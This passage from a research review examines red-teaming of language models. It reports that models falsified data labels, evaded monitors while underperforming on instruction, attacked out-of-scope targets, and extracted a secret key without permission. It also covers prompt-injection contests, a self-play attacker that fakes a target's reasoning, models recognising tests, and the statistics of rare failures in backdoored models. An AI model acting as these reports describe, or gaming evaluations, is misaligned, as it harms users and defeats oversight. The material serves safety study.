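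The results are weaker outside this setting. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine models, and fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. Success at recovering answers on the original biology test was also a poor predictor of how the models would do on a different biology test from the Institute. All the models derived from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

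Tampering is also less reliable for finding hidden goals. It can show that a model still has some knowledge or skill, because a little fine-tuning can't easily add either, but bad behaviour is much easier to add. Fine-tuning could make the locked model misbehave without its key, and it could do the same to a model that has no lock, so the misbehaviour wouldn't show that the model had a hidden goal.

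## Red-teaming of released models, including models that recognise a test

Released models have no planted problem that red teams can check their findings against, so the teams report which attacks worked and how much effort those attacks took.

The earliest large efforts used human attackers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers attack models of several sizes and found that models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research gave contractors software to help them make a story-writing system describe injuries. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time the contractors needed to find each failure.

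### Thousands of people against released models

Later contests were much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in March and April 2025. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, and the attackers tried to make them break explicit rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) worked, and every model failed on every behaviour the contest targeted.

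*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a harder task. The 464 participants could only insert text into something the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Real attackers would have a harder job, because the participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

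For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This shows that sustained attack keeps working, which matters to a company defending a product. But the count includes repeated use of the same trick in the same scenario, so it is weaker evidence that a red team keeps discovering new failures.

The same people attacked all the models, so if the capability-gap curve held, they would succeed less often against more capable targets. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak tendency in that direction, which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science exam, but attacks worked almost twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, though, the more capable models resisted better. Zou and colleagues also found little connection between a model's capability and how often attacks on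 it succeeded. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more.

In both contests, attacks that worked on robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. In the later contest, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, but none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A red team that practises only on easy targets may therefore collect many attacks that fail against the model it cares about. General strategies may carry over better than finished attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues' store of strategies did.

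A few people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single participant. The most widely used template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A large red team may be effective mainly because it is more likely to include someone who thinks of such a template.

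Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that basic manual techniques often worked as well as gradient searches, and sometimes better. They also point out that a model's abilities can make it easier to attack, because a large model may read and obey a harmful instruction in an encoding that a smaller model doesn't understand.

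### People against an automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people with an automated attacker on 29 scenarios that both had tried. In the automated search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote variations on earlier attempts, another model scored the results, and the most promising attempts were kept for the next round. This search broke 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries each. More than 500 people took part in the human contest, and together they broke all 29.

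The human total pools many independent attackers, while the search had only one run at each scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. The human attackers also varied in how much effort they put into each scenario.

This comparison shows that a varied group can find what one search misses, but not that a typical person attacks better than a program. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would help more than a longer one.

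Their other experiments show why a red team has to adapt to its target. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which were reported to stop almost all attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted every attack in a fixed set written earlier, but the adaptive search broke it in 75% of scenarios.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

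In July 2026, OpenAI described an attacker that it had trained for this work. *GPT-Red* began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and learned by attacking other models that were learning to resist it. Each round of this self-play works as follows:

1. The training system picks a defender model, gives it an ordinary task such as searching the web, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak a password.
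2. GPT-Red writes an attack for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as part of a web page. It tries the attack on the defender, sees the result and revises it.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
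5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI used about as much computation for this as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The variety of defenders was important because an attacker facing only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Facing many forced it to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses. The Go adversaries, by contrast, trained against a single opponent and transferred poorly to others.

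OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a reconstruction of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the target first. So part of GPT-Red's advantage came from testing its attacks, and the rest from training. In another experiment, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

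The comparison with people is uneven. GPT-5.1 joined the human contest only for its second main wave, so people made fewer attempts against it than against the other models. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. GPT-Red was attacking an older model than the one it came from, so this wasn't a case of a weaker red team testing a stronger model.

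One class of attack shows how hard it is to judge originality. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own thoughts. These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. But Zou and colleagues had already listed fabricated reasoning among the common strategies people used in their contest, which ended in April 2025. GPT-Red may still have found the idea independently.

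GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### When the target has trained on the attacker's output

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the reconstructed contest, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 is the successor to the model that GPT-Red came from, so this looks like a weaker attacker failing against a stronger target.

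But the result has at least two possible explanations. GPT-5.6 may resist because it is more capable, or because training on many of GPT-Red's attacks taught it to ignore them. OpenAI could distinguish between these by testing GPT-Red on a version of GPT-5.6 that had the same general training but none of those attacks. The steady decline across earlier models is ambiguous in the same way, because OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ on which).

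Some tests do show that the training generalized. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on whole datasets and one domain, agentic coding, that it had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every attack in a replay of the human contest, except one that the grader had scored wrongly. The replay is weaker evidence, because the contestants were attacking older models and could not adapt to GPT-5.6.

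The figure of 4% is an average over single attempts, so it understates how often an attacker who can try repeatedly will succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks that the organiser selected from newer public contests. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra.

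In the Go experiments, once KataGo had learned to beat existing adversaries, more training usually produced new ones that beat it. This suggests that a fairer test would be to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6. If GPT-Red still rarely succeeded after a lot more training, that would be much better evidence that a weaker attacker can't catch up.

OpenAI took a step towards this when it tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. An attacker that hadn't supplied any training data wrote half the prompts in each fixed test, and Astra still refused at high rates. But these prompts had originally targeted earlier models. OpenAI also used adaptive attackers that it had kept out of training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did.

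OpenAI also still relies on extensive searches before release. For GPT-5.6, it ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. These searches used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100 graphics processor. OpenAI's own experts and outsiders also ran tests.

GPT-Red is not a tool for finding hidden goals. It receives a specific goal for each attack, and an automatic check or a judge decides whether the attack worked. A red team looking for an unknown goal can't supply that goal or a way to judge success. If GPT-5.5 had a hidden goal, using its descendant GPT-Red would also bring back the recursion problem.

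### When the target recognises the test

A prompt injection tricks an agent into serving someone else's purpose. To test a scheming model, which already has a purpose of its own, the red team instead has to make the test look like real use.

By 2025, models could already tell tests from real use fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both and scored how well each model separated them, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test.

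The newer figures for OpenAI's models, from the Astra system card, come from monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test:

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests, very high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
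| The same tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | A mixture of models | 0.76% |

The last row shows that models occasionally suspect a test during real work. A schemer that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would lose few real opportunities to scheme and would avoid detection in many of Apollo's tests.

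Apollo, an independent evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a person asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

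A simple model shows how much awareness would have to distort the result. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it believes the situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of tests. Then

measured rate = r · (1 − a)

If Astra recognised 50.6% of the runs, its rate in the rest would be 0.17% / 0.494, or about 0.34%, which is still far below 36%. Awareness alone would explain the whole difference from Sol only if Astra recognised about 99.5% of the runs. So Astra probably improved on this task, unless it recognised nearly every run, mostly without mentioning it.

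There is a serious possibility that Astra recognises some tests without saying so. The news site Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so the true rate of test awareness may be higher than the measured one. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test without getting caught, the model could evade monitors designed to detect this.

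The formula also assumes that awareness affects only whether a model is caught in a test. A model might recognise tests of serious sabotage more often than small tests, or misbehave only in the situations that are hardest to fake. Averaging over all the tests would then understate the risk in the situations that matter most.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises with what appeared to be accidental internet access. Other language models simulated the tools, so Astra couldn't affect anything real. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off-limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

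Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and it sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the attacks would be weak evidence about real use. But a model that believes it is in a test can do real damage if it is wrong. The Institute notes that in real incidents, other companies' models wrongly dismissed parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

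Models' awareness of being tested appears to be rising further. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November 2026 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was in a test. This makes the similar scores less reassuring.

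### Tests built from real work

Building a test from real conversations can make it more convincing. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to models. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra produce a new one. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstruction of the original files. A monitor then looked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

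Astra received 34 flags of severity 3, which covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. Neither received a flag of severity 4, the level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages.

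To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and simulated versions of a task side by side and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Sol is weaker than Astra, so it may miss clues that Astra would notice. But Sol could compare the two versions, whereas Astra saw only one.

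Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, similar to the 53% reduction across all tasks, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI also found that the models reasoned about grading, rewards or monitoring at almost the same rate in the simulation as in real use.

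However, the monitor judged misbehaviour partly by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Some of the reduction could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Blatant actions such as deleting data would still be visible, but a deliberate mistake in research might look like an honest one.

Simulating past work also limits what a test can contain. Each new turn continues a conversation that another model may have begun, so a plan that Astra would carry out over many sessions couldn't develop. Old tasks also can't give a model a new opportunity, such as being put in charge of its successor's training for the first time. A realistic test is harder for the target to recognise, but it may still lack the situation that would trigger the failure.

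The locked model could treat all 54,218 tasks as real and still behave perfectly, because none of them contained its key. Its evaluation awareness would then be low, which would look reassuring.

### Suppressing awareness from inside

A red team with access to a model's activations can leave the scenario as it is and add a steering vector that makes the model less likely to represent the scenario as a test.

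Hua and colleagues tested this on a planted behaviour in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a 49-billion-parameter model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. Steering made the model write code as it would in real use, even when the cue was present. The researchers built the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so they didn't need an example of the hidden behaviour. But type hints are harmless, so the experiment didn't test steering on a model with a reason to resist it.

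Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test increased misaligned behaviour in some scenarios, though not beyond roughly the levels of earlier Claude models. This suggests that recognising tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, but not dramatically so.

A joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), altered the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the reasoning said the model was being tested, and more common when it said the model was not. This is better causal evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the belief and kept the scenario the same.

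Neither method reliably shows how a model behaves in real use. Models represent tests in ways that overlap with other ideas, such as fiction, suspicion of the user or the possibility of a trap. Suppressing all of these could make a well-behaved model careless, so that it misbehaves more even if it had never been pretending. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length would rule out general damage to the model, but not this more specific effect.

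A clean result is also ambiguous. The model may have no hidden goal, or the vector may have removed the model's stated awareness of being tested but left another representation that still controls its behaviour. A fall in stated awareness is consistent with both. Researchers can check whether the vector changes a planted behaviour that depends on awareness, as Hua and colleagues did, but a change shows only that the vector works for that behaviour.

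Like the activation searches, steering depends more on the red team's access to the model's internals than on how capable the team is. But the team still has to build a scenario in which a schemer would misbehave if it believed the scenario was real.

### Failures that leave no record

Many tests exist because a failure has already happened. Earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on extremely difficult hacking problems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then designed a test that gives models such problems while an easier, forbidden route is available. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. The UK institute also based its hacking exercises on real attacks by models.

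OpenAI therefore warns that Astra's score of zero doesn't show that it would respect every limit in real use. The test covered two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

Contests have a similar restriction. The organisers choose the behaviours in advance and pay participants to cause them, so the results measure how hard those behaviours are to cause. A participant who accidentally triggered a model's hidden goal might see an odd answer, score no points and move on.

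Developers also fix many of the failures they find before release. The remaining failures are disproportionately ones their searches missed, so a good record in testing isn't a straightforward guide to them. If a red team finds 100 failures and developers fix them all, the released model may have no failures left or thousands.

Monitoring real use adds evidence because it covers situations no tester invented. OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools. But a monitor records only the misbehaviour it detects, and a model whose hidden goal has not yet been triggered produces the same logs as a model with no hidden goal.

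## Estimating the rate of failures that no search has found

When a search finds no failures, a tester can still use the number of times the model behaved well to estimate how likely it is to fail later.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model has passed m tests without a failure and now faces n uses. Let p be the chance that it behaves acceptably on any one occasion. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger starts from a uniform prior, which treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. The calculation then runs as follows:

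1. A model with a given p passes all m tests with probability pᵐ. After the tests, the density for p is therefore proportional to pᵐ, and scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives (m + 1)pᵐ.
2. The same model gets through n uses without a failure with probability pⁿ. Averaging this over the new density gives ∫₀¹ (m + 1)pᵐ · pⁿ dp = (m + 1) / (m + n + 1).
3. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure:

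n / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% over the next million uses and about 1% over the next ten thousand. Over the next billion uses, the chance is 99.9%, and lowering it to 1% would take 99 billion clean tests.

These results depend heavily on the prior. The uniform prior assigns zero probability to the model never failing. Suppose the tester gives a 50% chance that the model never fails and applies the uniform prior otherwise. After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next million uses drops from 50% to about one in two million. But under this second prior, most imperfect models fail often, and only one in a thousand fails less than once per thousand uses. This would make a tester far too confident about a model with a rare trigger.

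Hubinger also considers deployments that can survive some failures. The chance of two or more failures is n(n − 1) / ((m + n)(m + n + 1)). For a million tests (m) and ten thousand uses (n), that is about one in 10,000, or about a hundredth of the chance of at least one failure.

### When tests and uses differ

The formula assumes that tests and uses are independent draws from the same distribution. If a scheming model can't tell them apart, its best option is to misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of passing. Suppose its goal is to misbehave at least once after release, and it gains nothing if the tests catch it. If it behaves well with probability p each time, the best p for it maximises pᵐ(1 − pⁿ), the chance of passing all m tests and then misbehaving at least once in n uses. The maximum is at pⁿ = m / (m + n), so a model that passes will later misbehave with probability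 n / (m + n), almost exactly what the formula gives. With a million tests and a million uses, it has a 50% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50% chance of misbehaving. Enough tests therefore limit the risk even from a scheming model, provided that it can't recognise them.

A schemer that recognises tests breaks the assumption. If it mistakes only 10,000 of a million tests for real use, only those 10,000 are evidence about what it does when it thinks it isn't being tested. With m = 10,000, the chance of a failure in a million uses is 99%. Even that estimate is too low if the schemer saves its misbehaviour for important opportunities that the tests don't contain.

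Tests built from real conversations come closer to meeting the formula's assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked how well such tests predict actual failure rates, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI deployments. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked.

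Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of responses. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses.

### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can learn more from each query by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 counts as safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is one in 10,000. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set grows, and their method forecasts how fast.

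It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line to larger numbers of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Assuming it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the tester can forecast, without having seen any failures, that the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

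Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of just the highest ten. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors:

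| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 50 times too high or low | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful output in up to 500,000 queries, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 300 times |

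Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, so a few very large misses must account for much of the average error. An underestimate makes a model look safer than it is, and the extreme-value method produced one in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

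One of their experiments tested whether forecasts could show an attacker with a fixed budget whether to generate queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Haiku could generate more queries for the same budget, and in some cases one of them was more dangerous than any from Sonnet. The forecasts picked the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that was better more often. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A red team can therefore use a small trial to decide whether to spend its budget on a weak attacker or a strong one.

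The forecasts held over at most three orders of magnitude, and extrapolating from a thousand tests to a billion uses would span six. The test queries and the simulated deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when old ones stop working.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a great many samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, but this leaves out every other wording that gives the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the alteration.

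For a query c, they draw k answers x₁ to x_k from the unsafe copy q and estimate the target's risk as

risk(c) ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ [ p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c) ] · h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ | c) and q(xᵢ | c) are the probabilities that the target and the copy assign to answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. An answer that the copy produces 5,000 times as often as the target gets a weight of 1/5,000.

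Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. There is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer. If half of the copy's answers are harmful, 500 samples from it contain about 250. If each harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a steering vector to the target's activations, which makes the copy less likely to refuse. A copy that differs too much from the target produces harmful answers that the target would almost never give, so a few rare answers with large weights can dominate the estimate. To prevent this, they mix the copy's token probabilities with the target's, or let the copy write only the first few tokens and the target write the rest. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling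 and produced matching estimates.

Plain sampling also showed how much a single answer can hide. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each one once with its most likely text. After 10,000 random samples per query, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. (The judge's mistakes may account for some of these.)

Small changes in wording can also change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewrite raised the estimated risk on Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about one in a million to 19%. So an estimate for one wording is weak evidence of the risk when another user asks the same thing in different words.

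They then used the 7,725 rewrites to test whether estimates on some queries predict the risk on others. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 1 in 1,000 queries exceeds τ, for example, the chance that at least one of 5,000 does is 99.3%. The predictions closely matched the results on the unseen queries. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set and the random split put rewrites of the same questions in both.

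### Inputs too rare to sample

These estimates concern rare answers to known queries, but if the danger is a rare input, the tester has to estimate how often such inputs occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem at the Alignment Research Center. They used small transformers that always output their most likely next token, and estimated how often a random input from a specified distribution would make a model output a particular token. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. To check their estimates, they ran the models on 2³² inputs, about four billion.

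One approach was importance sampling over inputs, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. In the other, the tester records the final activations for n ordinary inputs and splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. Combining every such part with every remainder gives n² artificial activations. The tester then counts how many of these would produce the token, without needing to find an input that does.

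Suppose a failure needs two conditions that each hold for one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs contains each condition about ten times, but if the conditions are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of containing an input with both. Recombining parts of these inputs reveals the failure and gives an estimated rate of one in a million. But if the two conditions tend to occur together, the true rate could be up to 1,000 times higher.

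Importance sampling gave the better estimates overall, but it has a serious weakness when failures are rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling's search often finds no suitable input, so the estimate is zero. The recombination method avoids this problem but tends to overestimate.

The paper's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the top-ranked output. It discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest, moves the copies at random within the range of plausible activations, and repeats. If a tenth survive each round and it takes nine rounds to reach the target, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. On models with one to four layers, this method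 was often more accurate than recombination, but recombination did better when the evaluation penalised underestimates heavily. A developer who fears a catastrophe more than a false alarm might therefore prefer recombination.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same principle to whole models with only black-box access. Their program generates prompts from random numbers and moves step by step towards those that cause longer or more repetitive answers. It needed as few as 200 queries to estimate the rate of severe cases, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the artificial prompts differ from what users write, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also works only for failures that vary in degree, such as excessive length.

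Estimating how often a failure occurs is closely related to finding examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for sampling the likely transcripts in which a rare behaviour occurs. A method that does this well also gives better importance-sampling estimates of the behaviour's rate.

### Estimates without running the model

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate a failure rate from the weights alone. It thinks this could expose a scheming model because even a very careful one should occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. The scheming model's probability of catastrophic behaviour in tests would be tiny but still much higher than a benign model's, because a benign model is extremely unlikely to carry out a complex catastrophic plan by accident. An estimate that was wrong by a large factor could still be used to distinguish the two models.

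The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* does this for simple networks with random weights. It starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) explains that this works because each unit in a wide layer adds up many inputs, so its values nearly follow a bell curve and a few statistics describe them well. Random sampling is almost useless for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of samples. With the same amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities that small with an error below 30%.

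Nobody has yet extended this to trained networks, where the deviations from a bell curve can matter most. The Center describes how its layer-by-layer approach can fail. In its example, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that doesn't retain how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

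If the method worked on trained networks, it would suit a red team less capable than its target. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that an algorithm would use the description of the network's structure, so the description could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

### When the trigger is missing from the sample

None of these calculations requires a red team as capable as its target, but each requires something else that a weak team may lack. The last column of the table shows what would happen with the locked model if none of the sampled inputs contained its key:

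| Method | What the red team needs | Result on the locked model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting clean tests | Tests that resemble real use, and a judge that recognises the failure | The same as for a safe model with the same record |
| Extreme-value forecast | Representative queries, and token probabilities or many samples | The same forecast as for a safe model |
| Importance sampling of answers | Weights, token probabilities and a judge | Correct for each query tested, with no information about the key |
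| Climbing towards a failure in stages | A score that shows which attempts come closer | No progress, because near misses look like any other input |
| Estimate from the weights | A method that works on trained networks, and a distribution of inputs | At best, the chance that the chosen distribution produces the key |

The extreme-value forecast fails because it assumes that the worst queries are more extreme versions of those already seen. In the locked model, queries that almost match the key score no higher than other queries, so no line fitted to the ten highest scores could predict what happens when the key appears.

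None of the five methods works if the judge can't recognise the failure. If the judge catches one harmful answer in a hundred, the estimate will be about a hundred times too low. A developer might still notice a suspiciously high rate, but the estimate will be zero if the judge never catches the harmful answers.

Even a perfect estimate from the weights would depend on the distribution of inputs. On random inputs, the locked model's failure rate is negligible, so a correct estimate would be negligible too, even if the key's owner planned to use the key. The same applies to a model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. A former researcher at the Center argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that any distribution a red team constructs would give the right factors an astronomically small probability, so training against the estimate would be unlikely to change this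 behavior.

The Center acknowledges the problem and hopes that an estimator can learn whatever information the model has about its future inputs. If a schemer expects someone to publish the factors, the estimate would then reflect that expectation. The former researcher doubts that this makes the task easier. If the schemer has an explicit belief about when its signal will come, the red team has to extract that belief from a model trying to hide it, and calculating how probabilities pass through the network doesn't obviously help.
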